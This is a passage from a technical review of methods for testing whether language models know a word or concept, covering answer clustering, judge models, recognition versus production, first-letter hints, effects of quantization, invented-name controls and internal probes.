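Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether such estimates predict accuracy. They sampled answers from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and used another language model to shorten each answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" fell into the same group. In models trained only to predict text, the size of the largest group was a good guide to accuracy; for example, a group with 70 percent of the answers was right about 70 percent of the time. This no longer held reliably after training to follow instructions, or when the models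 reasoned step by step before answering. For most models that people use, the size of a group therefore shows how often the model gives that answer but is not a reliable measure of how likely the answer is to be right.

The researchers' explanation is that a well-calibrated model can predict the meaning of its answer before settling on the wording. This fits evidence from models' internal activity that they often form a concept before choosing a word for it.

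The results depend on how the answers are sorted. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested common sorting tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers, using similarity scores where 1 is a perfect match. Sentence encoders, which turn a text into a list of numbers, gave contradictory answers an average score of 0.91, because the answers differed only in the key fact. Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, made the opposite mistake, giving correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence, an average of only 0.29.

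A sentence encoder may merge "unilateralism" with "isolationism" if the rest of the answer is the same. An entailment model may split one concept into several small groups, but it can also merge answers that should stay separate. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), 8 percent of 200 pairs that an entailment model had merged were clearly wrong merges.

*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, used a language model to group answers and acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on the level of abstraction. It instructed the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, but to separate those that recommend different drugs. These instructions conflict when two answers recommend different drugs of the same class. A test of whether a model knows one particular drug needs to separate such answers.

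Sampling removes the advantage of a longer written list, but a concept with many names can still have an advantage if the sorting tool accepts loose matches for it. Sampling can also miss improbable answers. A concept with a total probability of 0.02 will not appear in any of ten samples about 82 percent of the time.

### Letting another model judge the answer

A judge model grades an answer as correct or incorrect, and it works best when it has a reference answer to compare against. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that judges with a reference answer agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another, while judges without a reference answer agreed poorly with the human graders.

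Even with a reference answer, a judge may reject a correct synonym. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with reference answers wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A longer list of accepted names would probably reduce wrong rejections, but it again favors the concepts with the longest lists.

What counts as correct also depends on the judges' instructions. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) uses the majority verdict of three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and tells them to allow differences in capitals, hyphens and spaces but never to accept synonyms. Those instructions suit a test of whether a model knows a particular term, but in a test of whether it knows the concept, judges following them would mark "datura" wrong if the reference answer was "thorn apple".

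Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence from more than 350 models that the more accurate ones tend to make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. A judge that confuses the same words as the tested model may accept "isolationism" for "unilateralism". To check for this, a tester can give the judge answers already known to be right or wrong, including true synonyms and close but wrong terms, and count how many of each it accepts.

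A judge also sees only the answer that the software picked. If that answer is "puddle", the judge will correctly mark it wrong, and the tester will miss the 0.40 that the model gave to baths unless they sample more answers or add up the probabilities.

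## Asking for the word, offering it among options, and giving its first letter

Accepting every correct name makes a test fairer, but a model may still give none of them. To find out whether the model lacks the concept or only fails to produce the word, a tester can keep the definition the same and change how much of the word the model sees: nothing, the whole word among several options, or just its first letter.

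### From a definition to a word

In the reverse-dictionary task, a model reads a definition and supplies the word. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024), which has the same title as Ruscio and Thompson's later paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues gave this task to 15 openly downloadable models, including versions of Llama, Falcon and Pythia. The test covered 1,854 concrete objects. The prompts gave solved examples, with an arrow between definition and word, followed by a new definition and an arrow. Accuracy improved markedly with three examples and leveled off at about 12 to 24. Without examples, performance was 25.2 percent lower on average than with 24, so a model may fail only because the prompt doesn't make clear what kind of answer is wanted.

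The models did only slightly better on common words. Across the 117,659 words in WordNet, a database of English words and their definitions, the correlation between a word's frequency and the models' success was 0.14.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activity at the last arrow, before the first token of the answer. They compared this activity with the average for each category, such as animals or food. This let them identify the right category for about 90 percent of the objects when the models had read a definition, but for only about 60 to 85 percent when the models just had to repeat a word they had just read.

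A year later, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reported that Llama 3 70B gave the right word for 79.5 percent of definitions after one example and 89.5 percent after 24. To test whether the model was just copying labels from the prompt, they included an example that paired a definition with a false label, such as a random string of letters, and ended the prompt with the same definition. When this was the only example, the model copied the false label. As they added correct examples about other objects, it gave the right word more often.

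The model was therefore doing more than matching the definition to the nearest label, although it could have memorized some dictionary entries from its training text. Xu and colleagues also caution that models may not use these representations of concepts when they write ordinary text.

### Words that models fail to produce

Both of those studies mainly analyze the words that models get right, whereas Xia and colleagues built a test to study failures. They took 1,503 English definitions from WordNet and 903 Chinese ones from a dictionary by Taiwan's Ministry of Education. In a pilot, models had produced about 90 percent of words from a corpus of film subtitles, so the researchers took two-thirds of the English words from outside that corpus. They removed proper names and any definition that gave away part of the answer, such as one that used "abstaining" to define "abstention".

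Qwen2.5-72B then listed acceptable synonyms for each word and reworded the definitions so that no model could complete a dictionary entry from memory. It was one of the six models tested, which might have given the Qwen models an advantage. But the Qwen models failed more often than Llama models of about the same size, so any advantage was probably small.

Each model had 21 attempts at every word: one in which the software always took the most probable token, and 20 in which it sampled. The researchers counted a failure only if none of the 21 answers was acceptable. A word with a low probability can still, by chance, appear in none of them.

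The models also had to pick each word out of four options. The wrong options were usually a word with a similar spelling, a word whose definition overlapped with the one shown, and a random word of similar length and frequency. Each model saw the options in four orders, with the right word in a different position each time. The researchers counted a word as recognized if the model chose it at least three times and as unrecognized if the model chose it once or never. They left out words the model chose twice.

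| Model | English words never produced | Recognized for each unrecognized | Chinese words never produced | Recognized for each unrecognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 13.2 | 71.7% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.7% | 12.7 | 64.5% | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 16.1 | 61.0% | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.7% | 14.1 | 57.4% | 5.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 7.1 | 69.1% | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.5% | 7.8 | 58.0% | 3.8 |

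Qwen2.5-72B recognized 253 of the English words it never produced and did not recognize 18. For all six models combined, the ratio of recognized to unrecognized words was 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Larger models produced more of the words, but the ratio did not rise or fall steadily with size. Eight other models also recognized most of the words they failed to produce.

The researchers deliberately made the Chinese test harder, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the two languages. They also took the Chinese words from a Taiwanese dictionary but measured their frequency in mainland Chinese subtitles, which may overstate how common some of them are in the models' training text.

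### Why recognizing a word proves little

When the word is offered among options, a model can choose it correctly by recognizing only part of it. "Unilateralism" contains "unilateral", so a model that had never seen the longer word might still match it to a belief about acting alone.

To measure how far such guesswork could go, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that suited the definition but was wrong. The four models in this test chose the decoy in at least three of the four orders for 27.6 to 41.2 percent of the items. With the right word back in the list, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Some of that difference may reflect knowledge of the word, but the decoy also fitted the definition less well, so the researchers treat the difference as an upper limit on what such knowledge contributes.

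When an invented word replaced the right answer, the models chose it consistently for 7 to 43 percent of the items, presumably because they had ruled out the other three options.

Rarer words made the test easier. The researchers tried 500 unfamiliar words, such as "muntjac" (a small deer), and expected the models to recognize fewer of them. But when the models failed to name a word, they recognized it in all four orders of the options 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent in the main test. The wrong options for rare words tended to come from more distant subjects, so the models could eliminate them without knowing the right one.

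In another set of questions, about capitals, chemical elements and two-digit multiplications, Qwen2.5-72B recognized 100 of the 101 answers it had failed to produce. But a model can check a multiplication result by working it out, without having stored the answer.

People seem to gain much less from seeing the options. The closest human result that Xia and colleagues found came from different materials. When people had failed to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, they picked it from four options 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. Options can also mislead people. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, people did better without options on some questions, although overall they answered 59 percent correctly with options and 33 percent without.

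Xia and colleagues repeated the recognition test with harder options, taking all three wrong words from those whose definitions overlapped most with the definition shown. They also asked four of the models to define each word and had Qwen2.5-72B judge the definitions. The table shows the ratio of recognized to unrecognized words.

| Models | What counted as recognized | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
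| All six | Choosing the word from the original options | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| All six | Choosing it from the harder options | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Four | Choosing it from the original options | 10.0 | 4.3 |
| Four | Choosing it from the harder options and defining it | 3.90 | 1.66 |
| Four | The same, with every other failure counted as unrecognized | 1.70 | 0.65 |

The last two rows differ only in how they treat words that passed one test but not the other, or whose recognition result was unclear. On the strictest count, the models could recognize and define about 63 percent of the English words they had failed to produce, but only 39 percent of the Chinese words. The English finding therefore still holds, but more weakly, and most of the Chinese words now count as unrecognized.

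The strictest Chinese figure may be too low, because requiring an acceptable definition excludes some words that a model knows. Llama-3.1-8B gave acceptable definitions for only 78 percent of the Chinese words that it could readily produce. Because of the reversal curse, even a correct definition doesn't show that the model can produce the word from its meaning.

### Giving the first letter

A first-letter hint avoids the problem with offering options, because the model still has to produce the rest of the word. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) mention earlier memory studies that gave people the first letter of an answer. *Modeling the Mental Lexicon as Part of Long-Term and Working Memory* describes using hints in diagnosing language disorders, to distinguish words that a person can't retrieve from words that the person has lost or never learned.

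Letters also help language models. *Language Models are Crossword Solvers* (2024) gave models including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4-Turbo a clue, the length of the answer and some of its letters. In all but one case, the models did better when given a larger share of the letters. The experiment did not select words that the models had repeatedly failed to produce, so it can't show how often a hint would correct such failures.

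Xia and colleagues did select such words. They collected 5,178 failures from the six models, 1,938 in English and 3,240 in Chinese. They then repeated each original question in three runs, one without a hint, one with the correct first letter (or first character in Chinese), and one with a wrong letter or character. The table shows how often the model produced the right word at least once.

| | English | Chinese |
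|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

The result for "unilateralism" was unusually clear. Qwen2.5-72B produced the word in all 20 samples when given the first letter, "u", and in none when given no hint or a wrong letter.

The plain retry is an essential control because the researchers had chosen words that the models missed 21 times. Some of those misses were bad luck, so the models would have produced some of the words on a second try without a hint. In English, the hint raised the score by 61.6 points over the original score of zero, but by 50.3 points over the retry. In Chinese, the gain over the retry was 29.8 points. The hint helped every model in both languages, by between 14.3 and 54.6 points.

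A wrong letter is a useful second control but a poor baseline. A model that follows a wrong hint cannot give the right answer, so comparing correct and wrong letters would exaggerate how much the correct letter helps. The drop does show that the models used the particular letter and did not improve merely because the question contained a hint.

Step-by-step reasoning also recovered words without any hint. The original prompt told the models to reply with a single word. When the researchers instead told them to think about the meaning and list a few candidates first, the share of words the models produced was 31.1 points higher in English and 5.8 points higher in Chinese than on a retry with the same number of samples. Many of the English failures therefore depended on having to answer at once. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning also helps models recall facts, and they compare this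 to how people find a missing word by thinking of related things.

The hint also helped the models produce many words that they had not recognized among the options. In English, it worked for 49.1 percent of the unrecognized words and 62.8 percent of the recognized ones. In Chinese, it worked for 24.7 percent of the unrecognized words and 36.4 percent of the recognized ones. A tester who concluded that a model didn't know a concept because it chose the wrong option would often have been wrong.

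### Was the letter only choosing between good answers?

If a definition fits several words, the first letter may help only by indicating which one the tester wants. For example, "a poisonous plant" fits both datura and hemlock, so the letter "d" would help the model answer "datura" without showing that it knew more than its first answer suggested.

To check for this, three of the paper's authors judged the English definitions without seeing the models' answers. A majority decided that 330 of the 640 definitions in the hint experiment identified a single word. The other 310, a high share for a test of this kind, were too vague or also fitted another common word. The hint added 50.5 points for the clear definitions and 50.1 points for the rest, so ambiguous definitions can't explain most of the gain.

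The researchers also gave four models the definition and first letter of invented words. The models produced the intended word in none of 1,600 English cases and one of 1,596 Chinese cases, so they did not assemble the target from a letter and a definition alone. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for a real word and a single letter reveals almost nothing about the rest of an invented one.

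Decoys are a more demanding control because they are real words. When given a decoy's first letter, the models produced the decoy for 14 to 21 percent of the English definitions and 11 to 29 percent of the Chinese ones. When given the right word's first letter, they produced that word for 53 to 73 percent of the same English definitions and 20 to 46 percent of the Chinese ones.

Part of this difference came from the scoring, because any listed synonym counted as the right word but only one string counted as the decoy. When the researchers kept only definitions with a single accepted answer, the right word still appeared 2.0 to 2.9 times as often as the decoy in English and 1.6 to 2.0 times as often in Chinese.

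A hint can therefore lead a model to give a wrong word that merely fits the definition. If a model answers "datura" when given the letter "d", the tester should check how often it names a plausible but wrong plant when given that plant's first letter. Only a success rate well above that is good evidence that the model connects the definition with datura in particular.

### Retrieving a word or searching for one

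The experiment does not show how the hint works. The definition may already bring the model close to the right word, so that it needs only the letter to produce it, which Xia and colleagues call retrieval. Or the model may search among words that begin with the letter until it finds one that fits the definition, which they call constrained search.

An example with probabilities shows why the two are hard to separate. If a model takes perfect account of the letter, it drops every word that begins differently and divides all the probability among the rest:

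P(word | definition, letter) = P(word | definition) / Σ P(v | definition)

The sum runs over all the words v that begin with the letter, including the right one. Suppose that a definition gives "unilateralism" a probability of 0.005 and all other words beginning with "u" a total of 0.001. (These figures are invented.) In 20 samples, the model would produce "unilateralism" at least once only about 10 percent of the time. With the letter "u", its probability would be

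0.005 / (0.005 + 0.001) ≈ 0.83

The letter has only ruled out "isolationism" and other competing words, without adding to what the model knows about the meaning. The model could also get the same result by searching through words that begin with "u". Both explanations also predict that a wrong letter will suppress the right word.

Comparing equally good candidates might help separate retrieval from a search for any word that fits. Such a search should find a decoy about as often as the right word if both fit the definition equally well. Among English words with a similarly close fit, the right word appeared after its first letter 61.8 percent of the time and the decoy 32.9 percent. This favors retrieval, but the comparison used only 44 definitions, and the margin of error allows a difference of 8 to 48 points. The right word may also have been more common, or have appeared more often with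 similar wording in the training text, and a search could favor it for those reasons. In Chinese, the two rates were nearly the same (32.0 and 30.8 percent).

If the model is searching through words that begin with the given letter, the hint should work better when English has fewer of them. It worked for 65.3 percent of failures in the third of cases with the fewest such words, 62.9 percent in the middle third and 56.1 percent in the third with the most. This trend is consistent with a search, but it was small and not statistically significant.

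Models may not be able to search thoroughly for words that fit a rule. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in word puzzles with a limited set of letters, models never used forbidden letters but missed many valid words, so they were better at checking letters than at finding words. But the puzzles gave no definitions to narrow the search, so a model might do better with both a definition and a first letter.

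Xia and colleagues say that separating the explanations would require reading the right word from a model's internal activity before the hint. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tried something close to this with the small models Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. The models read descriptions of 200 objects that left out the objects' names. In the middle layers, the activity just before the answer resembled the activity for the right name more than that for ten comparable names.

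The important comparison is between names that the models could match to their descriptions but failed to produce, and similar names that they produced correctly. The resemblance was about equally strong for both groups. But when Cárdenas Piepereit copied the activity for a description into a prompt without a description, the probability of the right name rose less for the names the models had failed to produce. Measured against the effect of unrelated descriptions, the increase was typically 5 to 12 times smaller.

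This suggests that some information about a name is present before a failed answer, but less than before a successful one. The result doesn't settle how hints work. There were only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model, and copying the activity for a whole description is close to giving the model the description itself. The study also left out its planned first-letter tests.

For a tester who wants to know whether a model has a concept, the difference between retrieval and search may matter less than it seems, because both require the model to connect the word with at least part of its meaning. A search can use a link from the word to the meaning, even if the model never learned the link from the meaning to the word.

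A model that produces the right word after being given its first letter may still know little of the word's meaning. It could produce "unilateralism" after "u" if it knew only that the word names a political doctrine and no other doctrine beginning with "u" seemed likely. The tester should therefore follow a successful hint with questions that require more than a rough idea of the meaning, such as how unilateralism differs from isolationism.

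### Asking the model whether it knows the word

Asking a model whether it knows a word it can't produce is simpler, but its answer can be wrong. Xia and colleagues let each model give the word, reply "TOT" if it felt that it knew the word but could not retrieve it, or reply "DK" if it did not know it. In the unilateralism case, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" again. When the researchers rejected that answer and asked again in the same conversation, the model replied that it did not know the word, although it could recognize "unilateralism" and produce it with a hint.

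The researchers asked in the same conversation because models otherwise tended to answer about a different word. In a new conversation, for example, a model that could produce "adventure" from its definition guessed that the word began with "E", apparently because the definition suggested "escapade". Rejecting the wrong answer first made it clearer which word the question was about.

To test whether the reports were informative, the researchers compared the odds of a "TOT" reply for recognized words with the odds for unrecognized ones. An odds ratio of 1 means the reply is equally likely for both. The ratio was 0.90 in new conversations and 1.06 after a rejected answer. The second ratio has a margin of error from 0.75 to 1.50, so the reports may contain a little information that the experiment was too small to detect.

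The models differed far more in how often they replied "TOT" than in how many words they recognized. Among 14 models tested in English, Gemma-3-27B gave this reply 4 times and Mistral-7B 1,468 times, while the number of recognized failures ranged only from 132 to 521. How the researchers asked also made a large difference. Llama-3.1-70B replied "TOT" for 10 of 1,503 English words in new conversations, but for 78 percent of its recognized failures after the researchers had rejected its first answer.

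People do not read such reports directly from memory either. Koriat (1993) argued that a feeling of knowing depends on what comes to mind while trying to recall the answer, and presented experimental evidence against the idea that people have privileged access to an internal monitor. *Image Clarity Affects Tip-of-the-Tongue Rates for Faces* similarly describes the tip-of-the-tongue state as a judgment about what memory is likely to contain, based on whatever is accessible. A model's report could be useful in the same way if partial information about the word influenced it, but the experiment found no reliable sign of this.

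When the models rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recognizing the word, the ratings barely separated the words they could produce from those they could not. Even when the models were told to use the full range, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. How much the 20 sampled answers varied was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.81, as was the probability that a model assigned to its own answer being correct, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84.

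A tester can use these measures to tell when an answer is probably wrong, but they did not reliably show whether the model would recognize the right word. They may also reflect how hard a word is for models in general. The average failure rate of the other five models predicted whether a model would fail on a word better than any signal from the model itself, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93.

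## When a model uses a word without knowing its meaning

Giving a model the first letter of the answer or a list of options can bring out knowledge that a plain question misses, but a tester can also credit a model with knowledge it lacks. This mistake is especially easy to make when the model uses a word fluently. A model can write smooth sentences with a rare word it can't define, and it can describe a drug that doesn't exist by guessing from the ending of its name.

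### Writing a word and defining it

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) compared these abilities in 27 openly downloadable models of 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, before and after quantization. Quantization compresses a model by storing each of its weights (the numbers it has learned) in fewer bits, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. The rounding introduces small errors, which can damage the model's knowledge.

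The researchers tested models on 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", using two tasks. In one, the model had to write three sentences on a given topic that naturally included the word. In the other, it had to define the word in one sentence. Each model did both tasks in its original form, usually with 16 bits per weight, and at several levels of compression, typically down to about 2.6 bits.

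The original version of Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. The most compressed version answered that "dirge" was not a recognized English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". Yet it included the word every time the researchers asked for sentences with it. One sentence began "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", and in another a doctor prescribed a dirge to a patient.

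The table shows seven of the models before and after the strongest compression. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Texts that included the word | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 91 → 89 | 84 → 48 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 97 → 93 | 72 → 37 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89 → 58 | 82 → 32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 → 53 | 87 → 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96 → 92 | 89 → 77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95 → 91 | 90 → 87 |
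| Gemma-2-9B | 99 → 98 | 89 → 87 |

In the eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, the number of correct definitions fell by 20 to 67 percent. Granite-4.0-H-1B, for example, went from 362 correct definitions to 204, a loss of 43.6 percent. Of the 19 larger models, 15 lost at most 14 percent and one lost 43 percent. The other three stopped producing usable text.

The sentence task is much weaker evidence than the definitions. It supplied the word, so the model only had to copy it. The researchers checked whether the word appeared, but not whether the sentence used it correctly. They also assigned topics without regard to the word's meaning, so even a model that knew what a dirge is might have struggled to fit the word in. A high score therefore shows only that a model can include a word on request. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score even rose from 60 to 71 percent after compression, because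 the model had begun to repeat the word mechanically.

Software scored each definition by looking for one of about seven accepted synonyms or phrases for the word, so it rejected many correct answers that used other wording. To measure this error, the researchers had a judge model grade all 98,409 definitions in the study. Using the judge's grades changed the small models' losses by at most 8 percentage points, so strict scoring can't explain those losses.

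A model that can no longer define "dirge" may have lost only the link from the word to the concept. The researchers did not test this with other names for the concept, such as "lament".

### Rare words, small models and a misleading overall score

Singh and colleagues also asked 11 of the models, including all eight small ones, to define 100 common words, to check whether compression damages definitions more than copying simply because defining a word is harder. All eight small models lost a larger share of their rare-word than their common-word definitions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. LFM2-700M lost 41.8 percent of its rare-word definitions but none of its common-word score. Since the task was the same for both sets of words, its difficulty can't explain the difference.

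Within the list of 429 words, Granite-4.0-H-1B also lost rarer words more often. Of the words it had defined correctly before compression, it lost 57 percent of the rarest third and 37 percent of the least rare third.

Across the 23 models that still worked after the strongest compression, those with more parameters tended to keep more of their definitions (correlation 0.72). Token vocabulary size had almost no correlation with how well definitions survived (0.12), even though models with larger vocabularies split fewer rare words into pieces. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B share the same token vocabulary, but the smaller model lost 66.6 percent of its definitions and the larger one lost 3.6 percent. Parameter count may not be the whole cause, because larger models may also differ in other ways, such as their training.

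*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) suggests that the finding about rarity may not apply to all knowledge. According to Singh and colleagues, three compressed models with 8 to 9 billion parameters lost more accuracy on questions about popular subjects than on obscure ones. Those models were larger than the ones that lost most of their definitions here, and the questions tested facts instead of word meanings. The models also often stayed confident in answers that compression had made wrong, so their tone would not have alerted a tester to the errors.

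Developers often check a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

Lower perplexity is better, but because perplexity averages over all tokens, it can hide a severe loss in a few of them. Suppose compression makes one rare word in a 1,000-token text a thousand times less probable and changes nothing else. The perplexity rises by a factor of 1000^(1/1000), or only about 0.7 percent.

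Compression raised perplexity by similar amounts in Granite-4.0-H-1B (47.6 percent) and Qwen2.5-7B (44.7 percent), but Granite lost 43.6 percent of its definitions and Qwen lost 3.6 percent. Perplexity generally rose more in the models that lost more definitions, and in one of the unusable models it rose from 9 to 21,797, but it doesn't show which ability a model has lost.

Two compressed copies of the same model can lose different numbers of definitions. Llama-3.2-1B lost 61.1 percent of its definitions in one provider's file and 43.6 percent in another's, so a tester should examine the exact file that people will use. With more moderate compression, in a common 4-bit format, models with at least one billion parameters kept nearly all their definitions.

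### Guessing a meaning from parts of a name

A correct definition can also be misleading if the model worked it out from the word itself. Swaps between brand and generic names suggested that models may read a drug's type from the ending of its generic name. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested this directly with three kinds of name:

| Name | Beginning | Ending |
|---|---|---|
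| ampicillin | real | real |
| dimicillin | invented | real |
| dimiglimto | invented | invented |

"Ampicillin" is a real antibiotic. "Dimicillin" is a made-up word whose ending suggests an antibiotic, and "dimiglimto" is a made-up word that doesn't suggest any kind of medicine. The researchers made such sets from 653 real drugs and tested ten models on them, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B.

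In a multiple-choice test, the models had to say what each name meant. The options were the definition that fitted the real ending, two definitions of unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The models chose the fitting definition more often for names like "dimicillin" than for names like "dimiglimto". This difference was generally greater for larger models than for those with 7 billion parameters, probably because the larger models knew the endings better.

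The models also answered open questions, such as whether the drug was effective for a particular condition. They treated made-up names as real drugs more often when the names had real drug endings. The condition in each question suited the ending, which was an extra clue, but the pattern remained when the researchers asked only what the drug was. It also appeared with names built from everyday words, such as "tablecillin".

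For a real drug, a tester needs to know how much of the answer comes from the ending. Mo and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the right definition under different versions of the name:

ending's share = (p(real ending only) − p(all invented)) / (p(real name) − p(all invented))

As an invented example, suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 for "ampicillin", 0.70 for "dimicillin" and 0.10 for "dimiglimto". The ending's share is then (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, so a model that knew only what "-cillin" means would show three-quarters of the apparent knowledge of ampicillin.

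The researchers also tried the real beginning with an invented ending, and calculated how much of the result neither part could explain. They attributed this share to the whole name, which a model can recognize only if it has learned the particular drug. They then grouped the drugs by which share was largest. The table gives the main groups for three models with 7 billion parameters, and the percentage of multiple-choice questions about the real drugs that each model answered correctly. Meditron3 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra medical training.

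| What the answer depended on | Olmo 3 | Qwen2.5 | Meditron3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the whole name | 115 drugs (76.3%) | 157 drugs (78.8%) | 152 drugs (88.7%) |
| Mainly the ending | 120 drugs (74.2%) | 206 drugs (80.1%) | 204 drugs (84.8%) |
| No reliable effect of the real name | 384 drugs (20.6%) | 250 drugs (13.2%) | 242 drugs (24.4%) |

The first two rows have similar scores, so a tester who saw only the answers could not tell a drug the model knew from one whose type it had guessed. The scores are similar partly because both rows include only drugs whose real name clearly made the right definition more probable. Sorting the drugs also requires the model's probabilities, so the researchers could not apply the method to many commercial models.

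The models' explanations were no better guide. When the researchers asked for reasons in 70 cases where the answer depended on the ending, each of the three models chose the right definition in at least 51 but mentioned the ending in no more than three. A model can therefore explain what a drug does without disclosing that it guessed this from the drug's name.

Guessing from the ending of a drug's name is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when a model extends the guess to facts about the particular drug. Olmo 3 described antazoline, an antihistamine, as a drug that narrows blood vessels, apparently confusing it with naphazoline. It also credited the experimental cancer drug seliciclib with trial results from other drugs whose names end in "-ciclib". But it correctly described zolpidem and minocycline, for which its answers depended mainly on the whole name.

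### Invented names as a control

The first-letter experiment used pseudowords as answers, but a tester can also put an invented name in the question to see how much text a model generates about something that does not exist.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains 62,411 invented terms and names built from parts of real ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis", none of which appears in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Six widely used models treated them as real 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether they existed, and 33.4 percent of the time when asked what they meant. The gap was wider in Gemini 3.6 Flash, which treated 6.3 percent of a sample of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, and 41.6 percent when asked what they meant. Asking what a term means implies that it has a meaning, so a tester should ask both questions.

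Models that declined more often to answer about invented names also tended to decline more often about rare real names (a correlation of 0.78). The correlation with declining about common names was much weaker (0.31). A fluent answer about a rare term may therefore reflect no more knowledge than an answer about an invented one.

The test must also include real names, because a model could score perfectly on invented ones by never answering. The models that most often declined to explain invented terms, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also tended to decline more often on real, common concepts. Meditron3, in contrast, accepted most names of all three kinds in the drug experiment. In both cases, the difference between a model's scores on real and invented names is more informative than either score alone.

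Models often accept an invented drug without hedging. When Mo and colleagues checked three models' answers that accepted one, at most 34 percent expressed any uncertainty. Asking models to reason before answering made them reject more invented drugs, but also slightly more real ones.

Some invented words give a model little basis for guessing their meaning. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real Italian word. Software had made the pseudowords look Italian without deliberately adding meaningful endings. The models agreed with people's choices between 48.5 and 58.8 percent of the time, and only one result was significantly above the 50 percent expected by chance. A simpler program that compares letter sequences reached 66.3 percent, but it had an advantage because researchers had used it to select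 the pairs.

One possible reason is how models split words into tokens. GPT-4o splits the pseudoword "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian ending for small things, but it splits "silargloipe" into four pieces with no obvious meaning. For drug names, however, Mo and colleagues found no significant relation between how a tokenizer split a name and how much the model relied on its ending.

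A control name should contain the same clues as the real one. If a tester compares "ampicillin" only with "silargloipe", the model may pass just because it recognizes the ending "-cillin". Comparing it with "dimicillin", a made-up name with the same ending, shows what the model knows beyond the ending. Including a wholly invented name like "silargloipe" as well shows how readily the model accepts any name.

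### Asking for more than a definition

A model can also define a concept correctly and still be unable to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. But when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one. They also misjudged whether an example fitted the concept about 28 percent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time.

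GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then failed to complete a poem that followed it, even though it could tell that its words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues take such combinations as evidence that the models' understanding is incoherent. Some of the failures may instead come from a lack of writing skill, since writing a rhyming poem takes more than knowing what a rhyme scheme is. Judging a finished example takes less of that skill, so it is a better test of the concept.

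A tester should therefore ask about meaning and use separately and report both results for each word. For "dirge", one question could ask for a definition and another whether a band is more likely to play one at a wedding or a funeral. The spelling of "dirge" doesn't reveal the answer, and the model can't pass by copying the word into a sentence. If the model fails both questions, the tester can ask about a lament to see whether it knows the concept under another name.

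When the name contains a clue, the wrong options should fit that clue too. In the drug test, the wrong definitions came from unrelated drugs, so knowing what the name's ending meant was enough to reject them. Definitions of other antibiotics ending in "-cillin" would have made the test harder.

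## Reading a concept from the model's internal activity

The tests so far use only a model's answers or the probabilities it gives to words. But a model that answers "isolationism" instead of "unilateralism" may have represented the right concept in an earlier layer and lost it before the output. If anyone can download the model, a tester can record its internal activity and look for the concept there. The main tools are linear probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, and each needs something in advance that limits what it can find.

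### Three tools and what they need

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from internal activity. To build one for datura, a tester collects texts about datura and texts about other plants, runs them all through the model, and records the list of numbers h at one layer, often at the last token of each text. The tester then trains a list of weights w and a constant b so that

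P(datura) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

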